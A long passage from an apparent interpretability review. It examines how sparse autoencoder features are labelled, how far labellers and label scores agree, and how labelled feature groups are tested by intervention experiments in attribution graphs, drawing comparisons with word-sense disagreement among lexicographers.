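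The best label also depends on what people want it for. Someone looking for features related to crime might search 100,000 labels for "criminal law", and would probably miss a feature labelled "sentencing remarks". Labelling it "law" would be little better, since a large SAE could have hundreds of features with that label. "Criminal law, especially sentencing remarks" would work well for this search.

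The counts are not much help for steering, which means changing a feature's activation to change what the model writes. The only way to find out what effect this has is to try it. If raising the activation makes the model write like a judge passing sentence, "sentencing remarks" is the most useful label for steering, although it covers fewer than half of the passages that activate the feature.

An auditor might use the feature to check whether a model is drawing on criminal law in a task where it should not. When the feature is active, the passage is about law 95% of the time, about criminal law 85% of the time and a sentencing remark 45% of the time, so a broad label is the safer description of an active feature. A broad label is riskier if the auditor also wants to conclude from an inactive feature that a topic is absent, because the feature is inactive on 76% of the passages about law,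 32% of those about criminal law and 10% of the sentencing remarks. An auditor who has only the label "law" could clear many passages that are about law, so an audit needs the counts as well as the label.

### Whether a right level exists

Some researchers think the trouble comes from how SAEs are trained and that better training will fix it. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an SAE of unlimited size would return an ideal set of features, which smaller SAEs summarize. Bussmann and colleagues think a short-sighted training objective causes absorption and similar faults.

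Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, make the most detailed case for this view. They assume that a model builds its internal states from a fixed set of atomic features, few of which are active at once. They prove that, under certain conditions, an SAE with room for m features will recover an atom i whenever

pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

where pᵢ is how often the atom is active, T(m) is the combined frequency of all atoms outside the m most common, and C is a constant. As m grows, T(m) shrinks. A larger SAE should therefore keep the common atoms that a smaller one found and add rarer ones.

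Peng and colleagues illustrate the idea with someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day. This person could save effort by inventing the word "sidewalktree", but would then have trouble describing a tree anywhere else. Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" are more useful in the long run. They think a similar pressure may help explain why nearly all languages have words for things like rivers, the sky and the colour red.

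To test the theory, they trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models. About 70% of the feature directions in the SAEs with 4,096 features had a close match in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different data shared between 26% and 59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, an older way of finding directions in data. In one case, a general feature also came back after splitting. The best feature for words starting with "a" became less accurate as the SAEs grew, then recovered in the largest ones. This dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many active features per text as the largest, which suggests that splitting may result mainly from too tight a limit on active features.

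These results are compatible with Paulo and Belrose's, though the figures look much better. An SAE with 4,096 features has room mainly for common ones, while Paulo and Belrose's much larger SAEs include many rare ones, and both studies found that common features were generally more likely to recur. Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder directions to match. The theory does not yet explain the 30% of directions that did not persist. Embeddings of whole texts may also be easier to divide into features than the internal states of a model that generates text.

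Others think that how finely to divide features depends on the use. Leask and colleagues doubt that any one size of SAE gives a definitive list of features, and advise researchers to try several sizes and keep the one that suits the task. Paulo and Belrose regard features as a useful way to divide a model's internal state, though the model may not use the same divisions.

Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026), in *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, decide after training how finely to divide features. They start from an SAE with about 65,000 features, keep those related to a biology textbook, and arrange them in a hierarchy with a broader label for each group. For a given sentence, their system merges related features into groups to make the result readable, but keeps features separate if there is an important connection between them. The same features may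 therefore share one label for one sentence and have several labels for another.

The two positions conflict less over labels than over features. The largest SAE that Peng and colleagues trained has separate features for food, potatoes and hash browns. If these are atoms, atoms come at several levels of generality, and someone describing what the model did with a recipe still has to choose between "food" and "hash browns". Kilgarriff's argument applies to that choice, which depends on what the reader wants to know.

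It applies less well to features, because researchers can check whether a model makes a distinction. Bricken and colleagues found separate features for "the" in machine learning texts and in algebra texts. These features lead the model to predict different words, so merging them would hide a difference in the model's behavior. If two features had the same effect on everything a researcher was studying, one label would be enough for that study.

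## Agreement studies: whether independent labellers give the same answer

Two dictionaries can divide *knife* into different senses and both be right, but people working from the same list of senses should pick the same sense for the same line of text. If they often disagree, something is wrong with the list, the instructions or the labelling. Computational linguists have measured this kind of agreement since the 1990s, and interpretability researchers have begun to check how consistent feature labels and their scores are.

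### Measures of agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items on which labellers give the same answer. It can be high merely because one answer is very common. Suppose two labellers sort 100 lines into sense A and sense B. Each chooses A for 80 lines, and they agree on 80 lines (70 as A and 10 as B). If both had guessed, choosing A 80% of the time, they would still have agreed on

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

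or 68% of the lines. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than guessing would give. These two labellers agreed 80% of the time, but their kappa was only just over a third.

Other measures suit other kinds of data.

| Measure | Suitable for | Method |
|---|---|---|
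| Cohen's kappa | two labellers choosing categories | corrects raw agreement for chance, as above |
| Fleiss's kappa | three or more labellers choosing categories | averages agreement over all pairs of labellers and estimates chance from the whole group's choices |
| Krippendorff's alpha | any number of labellers, even with missing answers; also ranks and numbers | 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance) |
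| Intraclass correlation (ICC) | numerical scores | finds the share of variation that comes from lasting differences between items |

Alpha for the 100 lines is 0.378, almost the same as kappa. It differs slightly because it allows for the size of the sample.

For scores of features, the ICC is

ICC = B / (B + W)

where B is the variance between features and W is the variance among repeated scores of the same feature. If B is 0.03 and W is 0.01, the ICC is 0.75. By the convention that van der Ben and colleagues follow, 0.75 or more is good and anything below 0.5 is poor. Estimates can come out slightly negative when a feature's own scores differ more than the scores of different features do.

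An intraclass correlation (ICC) can be low because scores for the same feature vary a lot, or because the features all deserve similar scores. If every feature in a sample deserved a score of about 0.6, even tiny errors would give an ICC near zero.

### Three lexicographers and 363 hard items

The most detailed recent evidence on words comes from Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*. They took a standard test set of 4,917 words in context, each labelled with a WordNet sense, and had eight variants of the language model GPT-5.5 choose a sense for each word. They then sent three professional lexicographers the 363 items for which at least six variants chose a different sense from the existing label. Most of these items were hard, so the results do not show how often lexicographers disagree in general.

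The three lexicographers worked separately and could not see the existing label. For each item they chose the best sense or reported that they could not answer. The screen highlighted senses that earlier annotators or models had marked as plausible. The instructions warned that a highlight was not a hint, but the highlights may still have drawn the lexicographers towards the same few answers.

All three lexicographers gave the same answer for only 35.5% of the items, and Fleiss's kappa was 0.537. Kappa is higher than the three-way figure because it measures agreement between pairs. Pairs agreed on 47% to 59% of the items, with an average of 54%.

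Philippov and colleagues then merged WordNet's senses into coarser ones and recalculated the figures from the same answers. Three-way agreement rose to 63.1% and kappa to 0.740. The items that became unanimous included one from a report of a court ruling, which said there was no evidence that passion had driven the jury. Two lexicographers had chosen the everyday sense of *evidence* and one had chosen the legal sense. In another, a newspaper used *says* to quote a scientist. WordNet has separate senses for expressing something in words, uttering it aloud and declaring it as an opinion, and the text did not show whether he had spoken or written the words.

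Merging senses tends to raise agreement, even when the choice of senses is arbitrary. To allow for this, Philippov and colleagues also merged the senses at random 1,000 times, keeping the groups the same size. Random merging raised kappa by 0.093 on average, compared with 0.203 for the real groups. So nearly half of the improvement would have come from any list this coarse, and the rest came from merging senses that people confuse. The coarse senses were the researchers' own, developed for a learners' dictionary. Three public lists gave smaller improvements, with kappas from 0.575 to 0.683.

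Kappa also depends on how chance agreement is estimated. The researchers pooled the senses of all the words, which put chance agreement under 2%. But a lexicographer labelling *say* chooses only among the senses of *say*, so chance agreement is more likely than that estimate implies. When the researchers instead used the number of senses available for each item, the kappas fell to 0.43 for fine senses and 0.60 for coarse ones. Agreement was still higher for coarse senses.

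They also compared the lexicographers with GPT-5.5 and two other language models on the 307 items for which at least two lexicographers had chosen the same sense. With fine senses, lexicographers agreed with each other more (average kappa 0.600) than with the models (0.551). With coarse senses, the figures were 0.805 and 0.812, too close to show a difference. A language model can therefore agree with experts about as much as they agree with one another, at least if the distinctions are broad enough.

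### Earlier studies of sense labelling

Disagreement is also common on less carefully chosen material. In *The Basque task*, Agirre, Garcia and colleagues describe how two linguistics students labelled examples of 40 Basque words for Senseval-2, a competition for programs that choose word senses. The students agreed on 75% of the examples overall, but on over 95% for *kanal* ("channel") and only 52% for *herri*, which can mean a town, a people or a nation.

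Some disagreements were typing errors, but most were systematic. A referee found that each student had usually applied a consistent rule to a whole set of examples, but their rules differed. The students had discussed the definitions beforehand, but began to distinguish firmly between senses only after labelling a few examples. Agirre and colleagues think a meeting partway through would have helped. Lexicographers get a similar opportunity when they revise an entry as they read more lines.

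In *Detection of Non-recorded Word Senses in English and Swedish*, Lautenschlager, Sköldberg and colleagues (2024) asked annotators whether a single dictionary definition fitted a word in context. This sounds like an easier task, but the annotators still often disagreed. *Towards Automated Lexicography* (Ide, Nohejl and colleagues, 2026) mentions two older sets of results, which are included in the table.

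| Study | What the labellers did | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agirre and colleagues | chose senses of Basque words | raw agreement | 75% |
| Senseval-3, cited by Ide and colleagues | chose senses of English words | kappa | 0.35 |
| Jurgens (2013), cited by Ide and colleagues | labelled word senses by the most consistent of several methods | alpha | 0.22–0.51 |
| Lautenschlager and colleagues, English | judged whether a definition fitted | alpha | 0.27–0.56 |
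| Lautenschlager and colleagues, Swedish | judged whether a definition fitted | alpha | 0.32–0.66 |
| Philippov and colleagues, fine senses | chose senses for hard items | kappa | 0.54 |
| Philippov and colleagues, coarse senses | the same answers, regrouped | kappa | 0.74 |

The studies used different words, dictionaries and ways of estimating chance agreement, so small differences between rows mean little. But even fluent speakers with the definitions in front of them often disagree about word meanings. Feature labels are probably no more reliable, since they describe something nobody learned as a child.

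### How much label scores vary

Van der Ben and colleagues tested the consistency of the four usual scores for feature labels: simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. They used SAEs for two language models, the small Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B, and aimed for about 250 active features in each experiment. Then they changed one part of the procedure at a time:

- **Corpus:** passages from the Pile, C4, Wikipedia or computer code on GitHub. The Pile and C4 both contain general web text.
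- **Draw:** five random sets of ten passages, all from the 100 on which the feature was most active.
- **Explainer:** Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini.
- **Paraphrase:** the original label or one of three rewordings.

Gemini Flash was always the scorer. The table gives the ICC for Pythia and then for Apertus.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
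| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Paraphrase | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Rewording a label made little difference to its simulation and detection scores, and detection scores also stayed fairly stable when the explainer changed. But no score was reliable when the passages changed. For one feature in Pythia, the explainer wrote nearly the same label from all five draws, about algebraic equations and variable assignments. The detection score was 0.65 every time, but the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Since the labels were so similar, most of that variation must have come from the test passages.

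The near-zero ICCs for simulation across draws may also be partly due to shifts that raised or lowered the scores of many features together, which the ICC used here counts as inconsistency. On Pythia, the average simulation score for all the features was 0.52 in one draw and −0.12 in another. The averages for Apertus were similar and ranked the five draws in the same order. Each average covers well over 100 features, so chance effects on individual features should mostly cancel out, and the differences seem to come from the draws themselves.

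The features' rankings also changed from draw to draw, which would not happen if every score had shifted by the same amount. The ten features with the best simulation scores in one draw were no more likely than random features to be among the best ten in another. Anyone who scores features once and then selects the "most interpretable" ones for further study may be choosing them largely by luck.

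Detection has a different problem. Each score normally rests on 20 yes-or-no answers, ten for active passages and ten for inactive ones, so it can change only in steps of 0.05. Within a draw, the standard deviation of the features' detection scores was also about 0.05, so a single changed answer could move a feature a long way up or down the ranking, even though the average hardly changed from draw to draw. More test passages per feature would help. Fuzzing scores mostly stayed between 0.5 and 0.6, close to chance, which may be why even a paraphrase could change the features' order.

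Inconsistent scores are harder to interpret when the corpus changes, because a feature may really behave differently on code than on encyclopedia articles. But scores were also inconsistent between the Pile and C4, which are similar enough to make that explanation less convincing.

Van der Ben and colleagues then compared these effects with the effect of the SAE's architecture, using three types of SAE. For every score and both models, the four choices of procedure together accounted for far more of the variance than architecture did. In their detailed results, architecture accounted for at most 3% of the variance in seven of the eight cases. The exception was detection on Apertus, where it accounted for 15% (the main text gives 11%). If two papers report slightly different scores for two kinds of SAE, the difference may therefore come from the passages.

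Architecture may still matter. Different SAEs have different features, so the researchers could compare only the overall distributions of scores. The usual scores can also fail to show a large difference between SAEs, as they did with the much lower absorption in Matryoshka SAEs.

Van der Ben and colleagues recommend scoring the same features on several random draws and reporting how consistent the results are. They suggest caution if the ICC is below 0.5, or if the lists of best features overlap less than twice as much as expected by chance. Their experiments covered one layer of each model and one scorer, so other pipelines may be more or less stable. They also note that they tested whether scores are consistent, which is necessary for a good score but doesn't guarantee that it is correct.

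### Bad labels and bad features

When several explainers disagree about a feature, one of them may have written a bad label, or the feature may have no pattern to describe. Kim and colleagues designed DECODE to help experts tell these cases apart. They borrowed the idea from qualitative research, in which several people independently code the same interviews and their agreement is a sign of reliability. DECODE replaces the human coders with three language models, Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

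DECODE splits each explainer's label into phrases and groups similar phrases from different explainers. An explainer's phrases share a total weight of 1. A group's weight counts in full if all three explainers contributed to it, by half if two did, and not at all if only one did. The consensus score is the total divided by three. Suppose three explainers described feature 20,417, the invented "end of a dispute" feature, as follows:

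- "the end of a dispute"
- "the end of a dispute" and "legal settlements"
- "people agreeing"

The group for "the end of a dispute" has a weight of 1 + ½, which is halved to 0.75 because only two explainers contributed. The other phrases add nothing, so the consensus score is 0.75 / 3, or 0.25. The score would have been much higher if the software had treated "people agreeing" as similar enough to join the group. Agreement on labels thus depends on how finely one divides meanings, as it does for WordNet.

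An expert looks at the passages, the labels and the scores, and puts the feature into one of five categories.

| Category | Where the fault lies | What the expert finds |
|---|---|---|
| Well-Explained | nowhere | the labels match the pattern in the passages |
| Missed Syntax | label | the labels omit a shared form, such as a prefix |
| Missed Context | label | the labels omit a shared topic, field or tone |
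| Noisy Activation | feature | the passages have no coherent pattern |
| Incoherent Splitting | feature | two features divide one concept arbitrarily |

Only comparing two features can reveal incoherent splitting. One feature was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which had its own feature. Each label described its feature accurately, so checking the labels one at a time would not have revealed the problem.

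Three experts each spent about two hours classifying the 16,384 features of an SAE for Gemma 2 9B. They judged some by hand, and a classifier extended their judgements to the rest. Between 45% and 51% of features were well explained, and 43% to 46% had noisy activations. The explanation missed syntax or context for only 5% to 9%. If that is right, better instructions for the explainer would fix few of the failures, and retraining the SAE would help more.

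These percentages are rough, because each expert gave a final verdict by hand to at most 106 features. Kim and colleagues checked the verdicts on 233 features against a reference set that one of the authors prepared with help from Claude. Averaged over the five categories, the F1 was 0.60 to 0.65 for the experts' own verdicts and 0.23 to 0.29 for the classifier's. The reference set contained many unusually hard cases, so the classifier may do better on typical features.

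Kappa between pairs of experts ranged from 0.48 to 0.66, about the range found for word senses. The experts differed mainly in how strict they were about calling a feature well explained rather than noisy. Some "noisy" features may also have a pattern that people miss. The CircuitLens feature for things a text had already mentioned looked incoherent until the system hid the irrelevant words, so an expert could easily have dismissed it as noisy.

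The experts noticed problems that the scores alone did not show. A version of the procedure that used only fixed score thresholds identified 10% of the noisy features as noisy and classified 58% of them as well explained.

FADE, by Puri and colleagues, tries to distinguish bad labels from bad features without experts. It uses four scores, including purity and clarity. Low clarity means that texts written to fit the label do little to activate the feature, so the label may describe the wrong thing. If clarity is high but purity is low, the label probably describes one of the feature's several uses correctly. But clarity can also be low because the feature itself is erratic, in which case rewriting the label would not help.

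### How well language models write definitions

Poor labels could simply result from poor writing, so it is useful to know how well language models define ordinary words. Ide and colleagues had GPT-4o write entries for a Japanese learners' dictionary. They gave it each headword with its part of speech and, where needed, its pronunciation, but no examples of the word in use. Native speakers compared the results with reference definitions that a professional lexicographer had revised.

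The three judges scored the entries from 0 to 100 on four criteria. Precision was the share of the model's definitions that described a real sense, and recall was the share of the reference senses that the model covered. The other two criteria were whether the definitions were distinct from one another and whether they followed the style guide. The judges' average scores were 87, 89 and 89.

The judges agreed moderately well about which entries were better. Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings and is 1 if they match exactly, averaged 0.58 for the overall scores. But the researchers had excluded a fourth judge for agreeing least with the others. This is a reasonable precaution against careless work, but it also makes the remaining judges look more consistent.

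Newer models probably write better definitions. GPT-5.5 gave entries by Claude Sonnet 4.6 an average score of 93.5 when Claude's instructions included five examples. Their precision was 92, compared with 72 for the volunteer-written Wiktionary. Other studies that Ide and colleagues summarise were also favourable. In one, experts found ChatGPT's definitions for 15 English entries comparable to those of human lexicographers.

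Some of the mistakes also occur in feature labels. For the Japanese word for "big", Claude included the meaning "not worrying about small things", possibly because it confused the word with a phrase about having a broad heart. Jakubíček and Rundell, who generated 99 English entries with ChatGPT, noticed that it sometimes defined the same sense twice in different words, which they called "false polysemy". NeuronScope's three labels for a neuron that responded to "Rolla" and other towns appear to have the same fault.

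A language model can usually write a clear definition of a common word, because its training data contains many sentences using the word and often dictionary entries for it. A learned feature has no dictionary entry, and the explainer has only a few dozen passages to work from. Good results on words suggest that explainers' main difficulty is working out what a feature does, rather than putting it into words.

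### Whether agreement makes a label right

Kim and colleagues treat agreement among explainers as a sign of reliability, but warn that explainers may share biases. Agreement is a stronger sign when the explainers are more independent. Suppose three explainers are each wrong about 20% of features. If their mistakes were independent, all three would be wrong about only 0.8% of features (0.2³). If all their mistakes came from misleading passages that the three had in common, all three would be wrong about 20% of features.

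Most explainers are close to the second case, because they learned from much of the same text and researchers often show them the same passages. The buffer feature responded to both barriers and *Buffy*, but three explainers shown only the peak examples would probably all have written about barriers. Their agreement would have shown that the pattern was easy to see in those examples, but not whether it held in the rest. Some of DECODE's explainers worked from different sets of inputs, so their agreement is somewhat more informative.

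Reading the explainers' consensus can also influence the person checking it. One of DECODE's three experts read the consensus before looking at the passages. For one feature the consensus was "missing", and the expert searched for that idea, found little of it and rejected the labels. On a closer look, the expert found phrases such as "citation omitted", so the labels had been right. The expert reversed three verdicts in this way. The other two experts, who formed their own ideas from the passages first, did not have this problem.

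People who disagree can still produce a consistent set of answers if one of them settles the disputes. In the Basque study, the referee settled every dispute, and the best program that labelled all the examples matched the final answers 76% of the time, about as often as the two students had agreed with each other. The program had learned to imitate the referee, whose way of dividing the senses was only one of several reasonable ones. Agirre and colleagues did not conclude that it understood Basque as well as people do.

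The official labels can also be wrong. Under the old labels for Philippov and colleagues' test set, GPT-5.5 was marked wrong on 190 items for which lexicographers later chose the same sense as the model. It was marked right on only five items for which they later chose a different sense. This comparison favours GPT-5.5, because the lexicographers reviewed only items where its variants had rejected the label. Two models also disagreed with the labels in SemCor, a large collection of sense-labelled text, at almost the same rate: 21.3% for GPT-5.5 and 21.9% for Google's Gemma. Both disagreed most often about verbs. The researchers infer that SemCor's labels are at fault, but the two models could be making the same mistakes. The researchers' experiment in retraining other programs on the corrected labels, covered in the next section, provides better evidence.

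Labels for the same feature can also disagree even when they all score well. Van der Ben and colleagues labelled one Apertus feature from four corpora and got four unrelated labels: headings and titles, physical properties of objects, the attribution of statements, and assembly code. All four had simulation scores between 0.68 and 0.82. Each label only had to fit the corpus it came from. Bolukbasi and colleagues found the same problem with neurons in BERT.

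A label can be right about a feature without being evidence that the language model has learned anything. Before training, a language model has random weights, but it still represents each word by its own list of numbers. An SAE trained on those numbers could easily have a feature that is active only on *truce*. Every explainer would give that feature the same label, and the label would score very well. Researchers who want to know what a model has learned should therefore compare its SAE's label scores with those from an SAE trained on a randomly initialised copy of the model. If the scores are similar, they are not evidence of learning.

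Researchers can settle disputes about features by testing new sentences instead of counting votes. One of DECODE's experts asked for a way to do this, a box for typing in new text. Disagreements between explainers show which sentences to try. Where explainers agree, someone has to think of cases that all of them might have missed.

### Keeping the disagreements

Settling every dispute can throw away information. Philippov and colleagues describe a line of research that publishes and models disagreement between annotators instead of removing it as noise. They gave each item a single answer because a benchmark needs one, but they also released every lexicographer's choices and reasons.

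In one of their items, a sentence about cancer research mentioned "fundamental insights". One lexicographer took *fundamental* to mean "concerning basic principles", another took it to mean "far-reaching", and the third chose both, saying they fitted perfectly. The item had no majority answer, so it was dropped from the benchmark. But a dictionary editor would learn from it that the two senses can apply at once, which a single answer would have hidden.

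The same could be true of features. If some explainers call a feature "criminal law" and others call it "sentencing remarks", they may have chosen different levels of detail, and both labels could be useful. If some labels are about barriers and others about *Buffy*, the feature may have more than one use, and an average or a majority vote would hide the less common one.

But some disagreement is noise, such as the Basque students' typing errors. To tell the difference, a researcher could give the same passages to the same explainer several times. If its labels vary as much as they do between explainers or between draws of passages, the researcher can learn little about the feature from the disagreement. If it gives the same label each time but a different one when the passages change, the two sets of passages probably contain different patterns, and the researcher should keep both labels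 along with the passages that led to each.

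## Intervention experiments: what wrong labels do to the reading of a circuit

A single wrong label may do little harm. It matters more when researchers combine several labels to explain how a model reached an answer, because the explanation depends on all of them. They can test the explanation by changing the features and checking whether the answer changes as they would expect from the labels.

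### From a prompt to a labelled graph

To complete "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a person would probably think of Texas and then Austin. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for such intermediate steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using the method from *Circuit Tracing*, which Anthropic published the same year. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, note that studies of three models found much the same two steps for this prompt. The model first retrieves the state that contains the city, then that state's capital.

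The method produces an attribution graph. Researchers substitute transcoders for the parts of the model that process each token separately, then run the prompt. They calculate how much each active feature contributed directly to each later one, much as CircuitLens does. *Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, 2026) lists four kinds of node in the graph: the prompt's tokens, the active features, the possible next tokens, and error nodes, which represent what the transcoders failed to reproduce.

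Even a short prompt can give thousands of nodes, so researchers keep only the most influential. A node's influence is the share of the contributions to the answer that pass through it, directly or indirectly. Suppose that 50% of the direct contributions to "Austin" come from a feature for saying "Austin", 30% from a Texas feature and 20% from elsewhere. If the Texas feature also supplies 40% of what activates the "Austin" feature, its influence is

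0.30 + 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.50

or 50%. Someone then has to work out what the remaining features stand for and combine related ones into supernodes. This takes one to two hours per graph, according to Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*. Labels enter only after the pruning, but every later step depends on them.

| Step | What happens with the Dallas prompt | Where labels come in |
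|---|---|---|
| Trace | calculate what contributed to "Austin" | nowhere |
| Prune | keep the most influential features | nowhere |
| Label | describe a feature as "Texas and places in Texas" | each feature gets a label, usually from peak examples |
| Group | put the Texas features together and leave others out | labels often decide which features belong together |
| Name | call the group "Texas" | the group gets its own label |
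| Read | Dallas, then Texas, then Austin | the names become the steps of the explanation |
| Intervene | switch off "Texas" | the names determine which features to change and what to expect |

A supernode's label covers less than an ordinary feature label. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, point out that researchers may keep a feature with several meanings in a group because one of those meanings fits the prompt. This is like choosing the sense of a word in one concordance line, whereas labelling a feature is more like writing the dictionary entry. Researchers can choose the wrong sense even when the entry is correct.

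### Grouping features by their labels

Patel and colleagues studied Gemma 2 2B and automated the work with GPT-5 mini. For each feature, GPT-5 mini received five strongly activating passages, the tokens that the feature makes more or less likely, and the prompt, which it could use only to settle ambiguities. It wrote labels such as "Texas" for features that represent something and "say capital city" for features that make Gemma more likely to name something.

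GPT-5 mini then sorts the labels into supernodes. At this stage it receives the prompt and the model's three most likely next tokens, but not the passages. It forms groups from the 50 most influential features, assigns the others in batches, and finally merges, renames or drops groups. A small graph costs about five cents.

One feature in the Dallas graph was labelled "capital (economics)". Its passages were mostly about finance, yet it was active on a prompt about a state capital. The feature may respond to the word *capital* in any sense, with its strongest activations happening to come mostly from financial texts, or the model may represent both senses at once. The pipeline's instructions are to group such features under a name like "capital (general)". This avoids wrongly implying that finance plays a role in the circuit, but doesn't settle which explanation is right.

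Patel and colleagues compared their groups with human ones on 15 graphs that people had already annotated. A language model wrote a description of each group from its members' labels. A judge then used the description in two tests. In the first, it picked the group's feature from ten feature labels. In the second, it picked the five passages out of ten that had activated features in the group.

| Groups | Right label picked | Right passages picked |
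|---|---|---|
| Human | 67% | 82% |
| Automated, 100 most influential features | 83% | 82% |
| Automated, all features | 93% | 83% |
| Random | 22% | 55% |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% |

The first test compares labels with other labels. If the explainer had labelled every Texas feature "Oklahoma", the group "Oklahoma" would still have matched its members' labels perfectly. The automated groups also have an advantage on this test, because GPT-5 mini formed them from the labels. Only the second test uses evidence from the model, and the human and automated groups did about equally well on it.

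Patel and colleagues then tried 100 prompts like the Dallas one, half about US states and half about other countries. In 97 of them, the pipeline produced a supernode for the right state or country. The researchers found that it had missed the relevant features in two of the other three, and that the third prompt's pruned graph contained none. Switching off the state and country supernodes lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling their activations raised it.

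This is a good result on a question whose structure was already known. Addition was harder. Lindsey and colleagues had found that a model adds numbers along two parallel paths, one for the exact last digit and one for the rough size of the sum. Patel and colleagues ran their pipeline on about 200 additions. Only 12 of the 1,885 supernodes had names that described an arithmetic mechanism, and most were named after symbols in the prompt. The supernodes for 114 + 405 and 60 + 90 included "year digits" and "digits and currency".

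Those names probably describe where the features are usually active, since digits often occur in dates and prices, but they don't help explain a sum. Yet in a sample of 20 of these graphs, the judge picked the right label 87% of the time and the right passages 70% of the time. Labels can therefore be consistent with one another and fit their examples fairly well without explaining how the model got its answer.

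### Probe prompting

Birardi and Paulo rely less on peak examples. They have a language model write four or five short prompts about the concepts in the original prompt, then record where each feature is active. Fixed rules sort the features into four kinds: those that respond to one word, those that respond to a family of related words, those active throughout a phrase, and those that promote an upcoming word. Features of the same kind with the same name form a supernode.

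One feature seemed at first to detect the word "is", because it was active on that word in the Dallas prompt, but the probe results suggested a different interpretation.

| Prompt | Where the feature was most active | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of the state containing Dallas is | "is" | 3.6 |
| A major city in Texas, USA is Dallas | nowhere notable | |
| The capital city of Texas is Austin | "is", before "Austin" | 26.3 |
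| A state in the United States is Texas | nowhere notable | |
| The primary city … for a state is the capital city | "the", before "capital" | about 63 |

The feature did not activate on "is" before *Dallas* or *Texas* but did before *Austin*, and it activated most strongly on "the" before *capital*. Birardi and Paulo concluded that it promotes "capital", but they inferred this from where the feature was active and did not separately test its effect. "Say a capital" might be a better label, since it would also cover *Austin*. The probes did rule out "the word *is*", which someone looking only at the original prompt could easily have chosen.

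### Swapping one state for another

Birardi and Paulo tested the groups by trying to make the model answer a question about one state with the capital of another. They suppressed the features grouped under the first state and amplified those grouped under the second. They did not hold attention fixed, so the rest of the model could respond normally.

People had annotated only the Dallas graph, so the comparison with human groups used Austin as the target answer and each of the other 49 states as the starting point. The automated groups produced "Austin" for 40 states and the human groups for 38. The automated pipeline chose the features to suppress in both cases, so the comparison concerns only the features to amplify. The human groups used about four of these per attempt, compared with 97 for the automated groups.

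In a control experiment, none of the 49 swaps worked. The main text calls the features used in these swaps random, but the appendix describes them as the human-chosen features with their labels shuffled. If the appendix is right, the experiment directly tests wrong labels, since a researcher who trusted them would have amplified the wrong parts of the circuit. The features chosen using the shuffled labels also had less than a third as much total influence as those chosen using the original labels, which may partly explain why the swaps failed.

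An earlier version of the experiment used the pipeline's labels to choose among the 200 features with the most influence in the Dallas graph, and the swap worked for 82% of states. When the researchers amplified all 200 without using labels, it worked for 2%. But the version with labels could try seven combinations of groups for each state, compared with a single attempt without labels.

Birardi and Paulo also tested swaps between all pairs of states and in three other subjects. They counted a swap as successful if any combination of groups worked at any of the strengths they tried.

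| Question | Pairs | Labelled groups | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Author of the book with a character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First name of a picture's painter | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The random sets had as many features from each layer as the labelled ones, and also had several attempts, though fewer. The labelled groups' advantage is too large for their extra attempts to explain, except perhaps for paintings. The comparison with influential features covered only 56 of the painting pairs, and the difference there could easily have been due to chance.

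With a single standard attempt, the success rate for states is also lower, at 31.4% instead of 72.8%. The criterion for success was generous. One swap, from a painting by Georges Seurat to one by Claude Monet, counted even though the probability of "Claude" peaked at about 6%, and Birardi and Paulo call it a hit in name only.

Some of the failed interventions are more informative than the successful ones. To change the model's answer from the founder of Microsoft to Palmer Luckey, the founder of Oculus, the researchers amplified features grouped under Oculus. The model became likely to say "Rift", the name of an Oculus headset. Birardi and Paulo suggest that these groups represented products instead of companies. In another swap, the model said "Hutchinson", a city in Kansas, instead of the state capital, Topeka. "Kansas" was a reasonable label for those features, but it was too broad to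 predict their effect.

### Labels based on effects

An explanation of a circuit needs to include both what activates each feature and what the feature affects. Output-Centric labels, which Kopf and colleagues compared with PRISM's, already reflect such effects. ADAG, by Arora and colleagues, uses the prompts under study to measure both what activates each neuron and what the neuron affects. The same approach could work for features.

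For each neuron, ADAG estimates how much each token in the prompt contributed to its activation, and how much the neuron raised or lowered each likely next token. If two neurons' causes have similarity a and their effects have similarity b, their overall similarity is

2ab / (a + b)

with negative values of a or b replaced by zero. For a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, this gives 0.18, compared with 0.5 for an ordinary average. Two neurons that respond to "Dallas" will therefore not form a group if one promotes "Austin" and the other suppresses it. A grouping based only on peak examples could easily combine them.

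Language models then describe each group's causes and effects separately. Each description gets a simulation score, which uses the measured causes or effects instead of activations. On eight groups that people had formed for the Dallas circuit, the automated descriptions of causes scored about the same as an expert's (0.77 and 0.78). Descriptions of effects scored 0.81, compared with the expert's 0.65. The system had an advantage because it could choose the best of 20 attempts, but the expert's lower score on effects suggests that people also find them hard to describe.

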